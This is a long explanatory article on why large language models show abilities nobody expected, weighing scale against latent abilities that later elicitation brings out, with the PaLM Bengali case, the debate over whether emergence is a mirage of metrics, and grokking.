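# Why large AI models show capabilities nobody expected: access, scale and forecasting

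## What an unexpected capability is, and the two explanations for it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people also use them to write software, translate and do mathematics. Developers choose a training procedure and a very large body of text rather than programming each ability, then test the trained model to find out what it can do. The results have repeatedly surprised them. The larger versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do arithmetic although nobody had set out to teach them, and researchers were still discovering other abilities months after the release.

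Some researchers attribute such surprises to size. They think an ability appears once training grows past some point that nobody can predict. Others think the model often has the ability already, but it goes unnoticed until enough people have looked for it. If the first explanation is right, the risky moment is the training of a new, larger model, whereas the second implies that a model that has been on sale for a year may still have a dangerous ability that its developer's tests missed.

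### How a language model is made and used

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The core of the model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The function takes in a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. To produce everything a chatbot writes, the program repeats a loop in which it runs the function, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, and adds that token to the list.

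The parameters start as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs real text through the function, checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. If the true next token had probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 2.3 when *p* is one tenth. The pretraining loss is the average error on text outside the training set, and lower is better. Loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters, which together make up the scale of a training run.

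Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given an instruction, it may write more instructions instead of following it. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes ways to get the model to answer. Users can write a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer, such as "The translation of 'cat' in French is". Developers can also train the model further, either on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or by strengthening the behaviour that human judges prefer (reinforcement learning). Such training after pretraining is called post-training.

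Researchers measure what models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores improve less smoothly than loss. An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes performance on individual tasks as "more choppy": models could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached a certain size, and then their scores jumped.

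### Having an ability, showing it, noticing it, predicting it

A model can score low on a test even if it has the ability being tested. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) give the example of a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will make mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the skill. A language model's performance similarly depends on the wording of the prompt, the rule for picking tokens, and any software around the model. Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try", and they spend much of the paper defining "try" in a way that does not require a mind.

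"Reliably" also needs a number. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two cut-offs on a model's chance of solving a task. Below a value close to zero, success is practically impossible. Above a chosen higher value it counts as reliable, and in between, results vary a good deal from one attempt to the next. The way people use the model can carry a task across both cut-offs. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability

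$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a thousand, 5,000 attempts have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one success. This is useful only if something, such as a program that checks proofs, can identify the successful attempt. The number of attempts, *k*, must also be limited. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every token at random. Given unlimited attempts, it would eventually produce any text, but nobody would call it capable for that reason. So a capability is something a model can do reliably *when used in a stated way*, including a stated number of attempts and set of tools.

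When people say a model has "gained" an ability, they often conflate four events. The model acquires the ability when training changes its weights so that it can do the task. Someone then finds a way of using the model that brings the ability out, which researchers call elicitation. Someone recognises that the outputs show the ability. Someone may also have predicted it. Months can pass between these events, and each may involve different people. An ability that a model has acquired but nobody has yet elicited is a latent capability.

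Recognition can go wrong, but this step is easy to overlook because it seems to follow automatically from elicitation. Harding and Sharadin tell a model to answer 57 to every question, then ask it for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add. People can also mistake a real ability for luck or copying.

Whether an ability was unexpected depends on who was predicting and when, so the claim needs to specify both, such as the developer's staff on the day the model finished training. An ability that surprises a journalist may be familiar to the engineer who prepared the data. People can fail to predict an ability in two ways. They may have forecast a low score and been wrong, which leaves a record to check. Or they may never have considered the question, and as CSET points out, nobody can predict abilities that they did not think to measure.

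The usual word for unexpected capabilities, "emergent", does not help much. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, find that researchers use it both for sudden jumps in accuracy as models grow and for any ability that a model was not explicitly trained to have. An ability can easily fit one meaning but not the other. They would rather keep the word for its older sense in the study of complex systems, where it means that a system has reorganised itself so that a new and simpler description of it works. They think very few of the reported surprises meet that standard.

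### The two explanations

The scale explanation is that larger models can have abilities that smaller ones lack. Developers can accurately forecast a model's pretraining loss before training it, but the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and performance on a given task need not follow it. Bowman describes a common pattern in which one model consistently fails at a task and another, trained the same way at five or ten times the scale, does it well. Testing the smaller model would not reveal the ability, because the model doesn't have it. Bowman says a laboratory that pays for a larger model is "buying a mystery box", because it can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but can predict little about which ones.

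*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) strengthens the argument. It builds on a finding by Zhao and colleagues about models of the same size that started from different random numbers. On many tasks, some of these models succeed reliably and others fail completely, and the share that succeeds grows with size. If that holds for the largest models, a capability has no exact size threshold, larger models are just more likely to have it, and a developer who can afford only one big training run has one chance at getting it. That is far from certain, because the paper's own experiments stop at 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

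*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of the jumps as contested, since some disappear under a scoring rule that gives partial credit. But the scale explanation doesn't require sudden jumps. A slow rise also surprises people if nobody could predict when the score would become high enough to matter.

The access explanation starts from the gap between Kevin's skill and his score. A test tries a model in one particular way, so a failure shows only that the model can't do the task when used that way. CSET's general rule is that evaluations can show that a model has a capability but usually can't show that it lacks one. There are practically endless ways to use a model, and a developer's staff can try only a few before release. Afterwards many more people try many more things, and some of them may be able to fine-tune the model or download its weights and run it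 themselves. On this view, when a capability is discovered depends on when people look for it. Bowman's own example fits this explanation rather well, since people discovered that GPT-3 reasons better when asked to write out its steps only several months after OpenAI had put the model into wide use.

Experiments also support this. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites results in which base models, given enough attempts per problem, solve at least as many problems as their post-trained versions. In those cases, post-training seems mostly to have made existing abilities reliable. These results call for some caution because, by the formula above, a very large number of attempts can make a weak model look better than it is.

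Both explanations had appeared by 2021, when *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues) gave them in a single paragraph. The paper cites GPT-3's arithmetic as an ability that came with size. It also describes an image-generating system whose users found, after its release, that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (video-game software) to a request made the pictures markedly better.

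### Telling them apart

A thought experiment separates the two explanations by changing either the search for an ability or the scale of the model, while holding the other fixed. If a model that has failed at a task succeeds with the same weights once the search improves, through more people, better prompts, more attempts or added tools, the ability was latent. If models that differ only in scale are given the same prompts, tools and number of attempts, and the large ones show the ability while the small ones don't, scale produced it.

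Both changes may be necessary. Suppose a new prompt works on the large model but not on the small one, while the old prompt fails on both. Then the ability arrived with scale, but it went unused until someone wrote the new prompt. In such a case it makes little sense to ask which explanation is true, though one can still ask how much each change contributed.

Evidence for the access explanation is firmer than evidence for scale. One working prompt proves that a model had an ability, but no number of failed prompts proves that it lacked one. Someone could still find a better prompt for the smaller model, so a conclusion in favour of scale is always open to revision. Fine-tuning makes the two explanations harder to separate because it changes the model's weights. A few hundred examples of the desired format plausibly bring out an ability the model already has, while long training on the task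 itself would teach it that ability. The point at which elicitation becomes teaching is partly a matter of convention.

### A hard case: Bengali

In April 2023 the narrator of the American television programme *60 Minutes* said that a Google AI program had adapted on its own to prompts in Bengali, "which it was not trained to know" (CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*). James Manyika, a Google executive, made the narrower claim on air that after very little prompting in Bengali, the model could "translate all of Bengali".

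The model was PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, and its training data included Bengali. BuzzFeed News reported the correction by Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, who cited Google's own paper, where Bengali makes up 0.026 per cent of the data. PaLM's dataset held 780 billion tokens, so that share is roughly 200 million tokens. A Google spokesman replied that the company had never denied training on Bengali text, and that PaLM had learned by itself to translate and answer questions.

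This defence left a real surprise to explain, but only for about a month. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in 2022 that "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched the training data with automatic tools and found 43,046 such sentence pairs, along with 826,933 documents or fragments of documents in Bengali alone. Across 44 languages they counted more than 30 million pairs. The pairs were there unintentionally, because web pages and books contain translations. Automatic matching makes mistakes, and the team tested the quality of its pairs only for French, where they were nearly as useful as a standard translation dataset. Still, Pichai's statement could be right only if almost all the Bengali matches were false.

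The same paper contains both halves of the thought experiment. The table gives average scores for translation from English into 29 languages, including Bengali, that have relatively little training text. The scores use chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation matches a human one in short runs of letters.

| Model size (parameters) | Prompt without examples | Prompt with five examples |
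|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| 8 billion | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| 540 billion (PaLM) | 28.3 | 47.4 |

Each row of the table shows one model under different prompts. PaLM gains 19 points from five examples, so its first score understated what it could do. For Bengali, the plain prompt scored 27.8 because about a third of the output was in the wrong language. Writing the language names in their own languages instead of in English raised the score to 43.5, and five examples raised it to 47.2. The differences are larger down each column, which compares models under the same prompting. None of the prompts that Briakou and colleagues tried got the small models to translate usefully into these languages. The small models also trained on much less text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, and the jump from 8 to 540 billion parameters is too wide to show whether the ability came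 suddenly. But better prompts and a bigger model both clearly helped.

The surprise in 2023 came from not knowing what was in the training data, not from scale or access. Counting the sentence pairs in that data would have removed most of the surprise, with no change to the model or the prompts. Ignorance of the training data is thus a third source of surprise, and one has to rule it out before attributing a surprise to scale or access.

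The sentence pairs may not explain the ability. Briakou and colleagues retrained the small models without the detected translations and tested them, with no examples in the prompt, on translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English. On BLEU, another measure of overlap with human translations, the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 12.5 to 5.1, while the 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Larger models seem to depend less on ready-made translations. PaLM might have managed Bengali with none at all, but the question is open because the experiments stopped at 8 billion parameters.

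## Abilities that appear above a threshold of scale

Google's models with 1 and 8 billion parameters could hardly translate into Bengali and other languages with little training text, while PaLM, with 540 billion, could. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of results that follow this pattern and calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't.

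The idea comes from physics. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that nobody can understand a large collection of particles by extrapolating from the behaviour of a few. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, quotes his line that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Wei and colleagues replace the number of particles with the scale of a training run. They plot test score against scale for a family of models and look for a curve that stays at the level of random guessing and then turns upward.

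### The argument

These curves matter mainly because of what they seem to imply about models that nobody has trained yet:

1. On some tasks, models score no better than chance over a wide range of scale.
2. Above a certain scale, their scores rise steeply.
3. The scores of the smaller models give no hint of where the rise will begin.
4. The largest models still score at chance on some tasks, and further growth will lift some of those scores as well.

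It follows that larger models will have abilities that nobody could foresee by testing smaller ones.

The lack of warning comes from the flat part of the curve. A line through five scores at chance is horizontal, so extending it predicts that larger models will also score at chance. But this shows only that extrapolating that score fails as a forecasting method. Some other measurement of the small models might still show that they are getting closer to the ability, and much of the later dispute is about whether any measurement does.

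Wei and colleagues infer from past cases that further scaling could produce new abilities. As support, they cite dozens of tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance on these dozens of tasks, which the paper calls prime candidates for future emergence. Wei and colleagues also concede that some abilities may never appear, and that others may stop improving well before they become useful.

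A model's score on one task can jump while its pretraining loss falls smoothly, because a single task contributes very little to the average loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where a day's temperature is much harder to predict than the season's average. Suppose sums account for one token in 100,000, and the model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to zero. The overall loss then falls by 0.00005, too little to notice on a chart.

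Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic think companies keep buying what Bowman called a mystery box partly because a model's loss is predictable, which makes a large training run a safer investment.

### Thresholds on record

Wei and colleagues list the scale at which each ability first appeared. The table gives some of their entries, with training compute in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations in the training run). MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including history and law. Gopher and Chinchilla are DeepMind models, and LaMDA is an earlier Google model.

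| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
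| Maths word problems, writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The threshold is the scale at which a model's score first rises above chance, which can be far below the scale at which the ability becomes useful. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter model managed 8 per cent and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 per cent. A blind guess would be right about once in a thousand tries at best, so 8 per cent is real progress, but it is too low for the model to be useful for arithmetic. OpenAI had no model between those two sizes, so the data can't show how steeply accuracy rose within that thirteenfold increase in parameters.

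Memorised sums don't explain GPT-3's success at three-digit addition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, reports a search of the training data that found only 17 of the 2,000 additions used in the test. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also suggest that it was working the sums out.

Gopher shows the same pattern on MMLU, where each question has four options and random guessing would score 25 per cent. Its versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the full model scored 60 per cent. In a third, weaker example from Ganguli and colleagues, the share of a Google model's programs that solved a given programming problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent when the model doubled in size. This was a faster rise than at smaller sizes, but most of the programs still failed.

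These thresholds depend on how models are built and tested, and they tend to fall as people get better at both. Chinchilla passed the MMLU threshold with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about the same compute. Wei and colleagues also count 14 BIG-bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. In early work, training models to follow instructions helped only those with 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

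### Word in Context

The last row of the table is the best evidence that a flat curve can mislead experts. In the Word in Context test, the model is given two sentences that share a word, such as "bank", and has to determine whether the word has the same meaning in both. With one worked example in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 did no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3 had trouble comparing two sentences because of its design. GPT-3 reads text from left to right and learns by predicting the next token, and they thought the task might call for a model that reads in both directions or learns by filling in gaps. They proposed building one about the size of GPT-3. PaLM then beat chance with a left-to-right design. Its score jumped between the 62-billion-parameter version, which had used about as much compute as GPT-3, and the 540-billion-parameter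 version. Because both versions belong to the same family, comparing them shows the effect of scale better than comparing PaLM with GPT-3, which differ in much besides size.

The prompt also affected scores on this test. A few months before PaLM, Microsoft and Nvidia described a left-to-right model with 530 billion parameters. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that it scored 51.25 per cent with one example and 58.46 per cent with several. GPT-3 had reached about 55 per cent with several examples, though Wei and colleagues note that this small lead over chance disappeared on the official test questions. A model almost as large as PaLM was therefore still near chance with one example, which suggests that the number of parameters doesn't set the threshold. OpenAI's researchers were still wrong to take the flat line for a limit of the design, since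 more scale was enough to get past it.

### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

A jump in a score need not mean a jump in the model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. The three Stanford researchers start from a model that improves smoothly. Suppose its average error per token falls steadily as the number of parameters *N* grows:

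$$\text{loss}(N)=\left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a},\qquad a>0,$$

where *c* and *a* are constants. Because the loss is −log *p*, the probability that the model gets a single token right is

$$p=e^{-\text{loss}(N)}.$$

This also rises smoothly. Now suppose the answer is *L* tokens long, and the examiner gives a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is

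$$\text{accuracy}\approx p^{L}=e^{-L\times\text{loss}(N)}.$$

An examiner who instead counts the wrong tokens would expect to find about *L*(1 − *p*) of them. For an answer of ten tokens, the two ways of marking give very different pictures:

| Chance that one token is right (*p*) | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
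| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Between the first two rows, the model's errors fall from five to two, but its accuracy is still only about 11 per cent. Between the last two rows, its errors fall by less than half an error, and its accuracy rises by 30 points. Accuracy therefore stays low during most of the model's learning and rises mostly at the end.

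Under this formula, scores rise fairly steeply but without a sudden jump. Suppose that a tenfold increase in size halves the loss, and that the smallest model has *p* = 0.5. Five models, each ten times larger than the last, would then score 0.1, 3, 18, 42 and 65 per cent. For this to look like a sudden jump, the data must also have gaps. Researchers who trained only the second and fourth models would see scores of 3 and 42 per cent. A small test also hides early progress. The smallest model would get about one question in a thousand right, so on a test of 100 questions it would score zero nine times out of ten.

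The formula doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter and the sudden change comes from a cut-off. The model gets the point if the right option has the highest probability. If that probability rises from 32 to 34 per cent while the most probable wrong option stays at 33, the mark goes from zero to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a hidden score improves gradually with scale and the test records only whether it has passed a fixed threshold. On a whole exam, though, the average will jump only if the model passes the cut-off on many questions at about the same scale. Questions of widely varying difficulty would produce a gradual rise, so the cut-off alone explains MMLU results less completely than *p*^*L* explains arithmetic results.

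### The tests of the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on GPT-3 and its descendants, using four sizes that OpenAI then offered to the public. They asked for products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers, and scored the same outputs in two ways. As model size increased, accuracy on the longer answers jumped, while the number of single-token corrections needed to reach the right answer fell smoothly. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest models got some answers completely right, more often than by chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer roughly as *p*^*L* predicts, even though errors on neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

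Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-bench, where researchers had marked certain results by hand as emergent. More than 92 per cent of these appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other awarding the point if the model gave the correct option the highest probability. This does not show that 92 per cent of the jumps would vanish under another rule, and the concentration would be unremarkable if most of the tasks used those two rules anyway. A more direct test was to re-mark LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. The jumps vanished in the few tasks they examined.

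In their last test, they produced jumps on purpose. They trained image models of increasing size, in an area where nobody had reported emergent abilities, and the ordinary error fell smoothly. They then rescored the models, either counting only the images that a model reproduced to within a chosen error or giving a point only when it classified every image in a set correctly. The resulting curves looked like the well-known ones from language models. This proves that a scoring rule can make abilities appear emergent, but it doesn't show how often that has happened.

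Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in their paper should be taken to mean that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring answers by exact match can disguise gradual progress. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the models' loss on the right answer improved while their accuracy was still at chance. But they thought the scoring method didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only has to choose an option.

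### Replies to the objection

Berti and colleagues reply that a score that gives partial credit may measure the wrong thing. In their example, a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724. Only one digit is wrong, so the model gets nearly full marks, but its answer is off by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plot the results of the enlarged test on an axis where each step is a factor of ten, which makes a large gain, from below 10 per cent to nearly 100, look modest.

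Berti and colleagues make a weaker argument when they list tasks where scores jump even with partial credit. One is French-to-English translation, which researchers score with BLEU. BLEU gives partial credit but can still change abruptly, because it counts matching runs of several words and can fall to zero if no long runs match. Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that BLEU, too, can turn a small change in errors into a large change in score.

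Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give a better reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested saved copies at regular points during training, which gave them many more data points than a handful of finished models would. They plotted scores on twelve benchmarks against pretraining loss instead of model size.

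On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and two sets of maths word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. On these, models of all three sizes scored no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size. Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that models with lower pretraining loss have and models with higher loss lack.

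Their definition can account for the older thresholds in size. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls towards a minimum ℓ<sub>∞</sub> as the model grows:

$$\text{loss}(N)=\ell_\infty+\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{a}.$$

If an ability appears once the loss is below some value η, it will appear in models with at least

$$N^{*}=N_0\,(\eta-\ell_\infty)^{-1/a}$$

parameters. More training text lowers the loss at any given size, so a smaller model can get there too. That fits the way the recorded thresholds have fallen.

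Du and colleagues then repeated the analysis for the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option stayed at chance until the same loss, and then rose. The Brier score did improve earlier, but this is deceptive. A model that always answers A with complete certainty has an error of 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. If it learns to give each of the four options 25 per cent, its error is

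$$0.75^2+3\times0.25^2=0.75.$$

On a four-option exam, a model that knows nothing about the subject can halve its average Brier score, a measure of error, from 1.5 to 0.75 by giving every option equal probability instead of guessing with full confidence. Du and colleagues found that models scored no better than 0.75 until their loss fell to a threshold. Because the Brier score gives partial credit, this result answers the objection that all-or-nothing marking creates the jumps in ability, at least for these exams. It also casts some doubt on the claim that re-marking with the Brier score makes the jumps disappear.

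Du and colleagues found that scores climb gradually after the threshold, which is better evidence for a long period at chance than for a sudden leap. They used continuous measures only on the two multiple-choice exams. For the maths problems they counted exact final answers, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection, that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden, still applies there. The threshold loss of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

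### When the same training gives different results

Researchers in both camps usually train one model at each size and draw a line through the results. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 small models at each size, which differed only in random factors such as their starting weights. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, models that had learned a general method and models that had not, with few in between.

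The share of models in the successful group rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model per size is therefore likely to see a jump, but could by luck see a smooth line. To check whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues instead measured the error on the worst token in each answer, and still found both groups.

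The researchers also found a real minimum size. Models with a single layer of computation were perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but never succeeded on longer ones, however wide the models were. This minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so a study with one model per size would put the threshold too high.

Training a large language model 80 times would be too expensive, so the researchers took small, already trained models from the Qwen family, replaced the last layers with random numbers, and trained them further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a four-option exam. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, the 80 copies of the model with half a billion parameters split into a group that scored almost zero and a group that scored 25 per cent or more. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored in the higher range. Guessing would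 score about 25 per cent, so a score of zero means that the model was not giving valid answers. The successful copies had therefore probably learned mainly to reply in the required form.

Some famous jumps on MMLU may therefore reflect the answer format rather than the knowledge being tested. In that case, the larger model may have gained little except the ability to show what smaller ones already knew, which would favour the access explanation. The results of Du and colleagues count against this as a general explanation. Their models improved from the start on another multiple-choice test with a similar format, in which they answered questions about a given passage. Du and colleagues think MMLU scores stay flat for longer because the questions are harder.

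### Sharpness and unpredictability

Schaeffer and colleagues say that emergent abilities are supposed to have two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. These properties are separate, and a smooth curve found later does not show that an ability was predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues drew their curves for models that already existed. To forecast an ability, someone has to choose the right measure in advance, apply it to small models, and extend the line to a model that nobody has trained yet.

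Even a good forecast of per-token accuracy, which improves smoothly with scale, may not be enough to predict when a model will be able to do a longer task. If a task needs many correct tokens in a row, the chance of success is the product of their probabilities. This helps explain why the ability seems to appear suddenly, but it also magnifies small forecasting errors. For example, if a short computer program needs 100 correct tokens and each is right with probability 0.98, the program works 13 per cent of the time. At 0.99 it works 37 per cent of the time, and at 0.995, 61 per cent. A forecaster who is wrong by one percentage point about single tokens could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly three about whole programs.

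Predicting only the smooth measure is not enough for many purposes. A user wants to know whether a program runs, and a safety tester wants to know whether an attack on a computer works. An answer that is 98 per cent right is of little use to either. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the best measure depends on what people want, and that they know of no research on whether human judgement itself works with cut-offs.

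A sharp change can also be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. If abilities appear at a fixed loss, a developer who knows that value and can forecast the loss can predict roughly when they will appear. But Du and colleagues found the value by training models past it, which isn't possible for an ability that no model has yet shown. Wei and colleagues had a similar problem. Their smooth curves revealed hidden progress, but they couldn't use them to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. Researchers have since tried to turn such hidden progress into forecasts, with mixed success.

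So the scale explanation doesn't depend on abilities appearing sharply. It does require that larger models can do things smaller ones can't, but Quanta Magazine's report on the dispute says nobody denies this, including the three Stanford researchers. The flat-curve argument is much weaker if small models show measurable progress, because there would then be some warning. But a warning helps only people who know which task to measure, and it remains uncertain when measured progress will become a usable ability.

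### Is a sudden gain emergence?

Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergence" for its older scientific sense, and they think people debating the curves are looking for it in the wrong place. Their example is a fluid. In principle, one could track each of its huge number of molecules, but engineers can predict how it flows from a few properties of the whole fluid, such as its total mass and pressure. The fluid is emergent because this shorter description works without the details of the molecules, and emergence in this sense doesn't have to be sudden.

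Krakauer and colleagues take Anderson's slogan "more is different" to mean that large systems need new variables and new laws. Wei and colleagues borrowed the slogan to describe a steep rise in a score, which Anderson's argument doesn't require. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may fail until a programmer adds the last missing piece and then work perfectly, but nobody would call the program emergent because its performance jumped.

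Krakauer and colleagues doubt that the appearance of new abilities in language models is comparable to water freezing. Water freezes when one quantity, the temperature, changes, whereas increasing a model's "scale" can mean changing billions of parameters, adding text full of facts and human reasoning, or both. They call physical cases "knowledge-out", because complicated behaviour comes out of simple parts that follow simple rules, and language models "knowledge-in", because training puts a great deal of structure into every part. An impressive new skill may therefore just be something the model learned from its data. To show emergence, researchers would have to find a simpler internal organisation that explains the skill.

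Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence, among them compressed internal representations and the reuse of what a system learned on one task for another. They find a few promising cases, including a small model that was trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. They are cautious even about this case, because another team described the representation as a collection of separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the model uses it to choose moves is weak.

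This is a persuasive criticism of the word, but it does little to weaken the argument about surprise. A developer who fails to foresee a dangerous ability has the same problem whether or not a simpler description of the network exists. The criticism does change the kind of evidence to look for. If a steep rise in a score comes with a reorganisation inside the model, researchers might be able to detect the reorganisation before the score rises.

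### The dispute in 2026

By 2026 it was hard to argue that the choice of metric explained all of the reported jumps in ability, or none of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, attributes some of the jumps to the metric but not others, because researchers have also seen abrupt changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during training. The review does not settle which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

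Berti and colleagues describe two newer studies that seem at first sight to point in opposite directions. Sun and Wang studied two collections of public models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. None of twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition in scores that Wei and colleagues had described. Gu and others trained models on web text mixed with a small set of invented biographies. The models memorised almost nothing from the biographies below a certain model size, or below a certain share of biographies in the mixture, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that threshold they began to learn, and the loss also changed sharply.

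These results are compatible because Sun and Wang pooled models from many developers, with different data and training methods. If each family has its own threshold, or if success is partly luck, as Zhao and colleagues found, the average over thousands of models will rise gradually even when individual models change abruptly. That average is useful for estimating what a typical model of a given size can do, but much less useful for predicting what the next model from a particular developer can do.

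*From Approximation to Emergence* proposes a sensible standard for future claims. A jump in ability is more convincing if it still appears with a different metric, different test questions and a different prompt, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it. Few of the classic examples meet all these conditions. Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 emergent abilities, and Berti and colleagues report that for most of them nobody has yet tested whether an internal mechanism accounts for the change.

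## What could make an ability arrive suddenly in training

Most of what researchers know about what causes sudden gains comes from networks small enough to analyze in detail. They save copies of one network throughout its training to see when an ability appears, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. A jump during training can look like a threshold of scale because larger training runs tend to process more text. For example, if an ability appears after 300 billion tokens, a model trained on 200 billion will lack it and one trained on 400 billion will have it.

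### Grokking

Some networks memorise their training examples and learn the general rule only much later, a pattern researchers call grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs did not show that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on half of all possible equations and tested it on the other half.

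The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 training steps. It made very little progress on the test equations until about 100,000 steps and approached a perfect score on them only near a million. Anyone who had stopped training at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait. They trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and then reconstructed its method from its weights. The network turns each number into an angle. Angles add up, and full turns drop out, which takes care of the wrapping around. For the sum *a* + *b*, it gives each candidate answer *c* a score built from terms of the form

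$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. For 100 + 50, the total is one full turn with 37 left over, so 37 scores highest. With a single value of *k*, some wrong answers score nearly as high, but the network adds the waves for five values of *k*, which all peak together only at the right answer.

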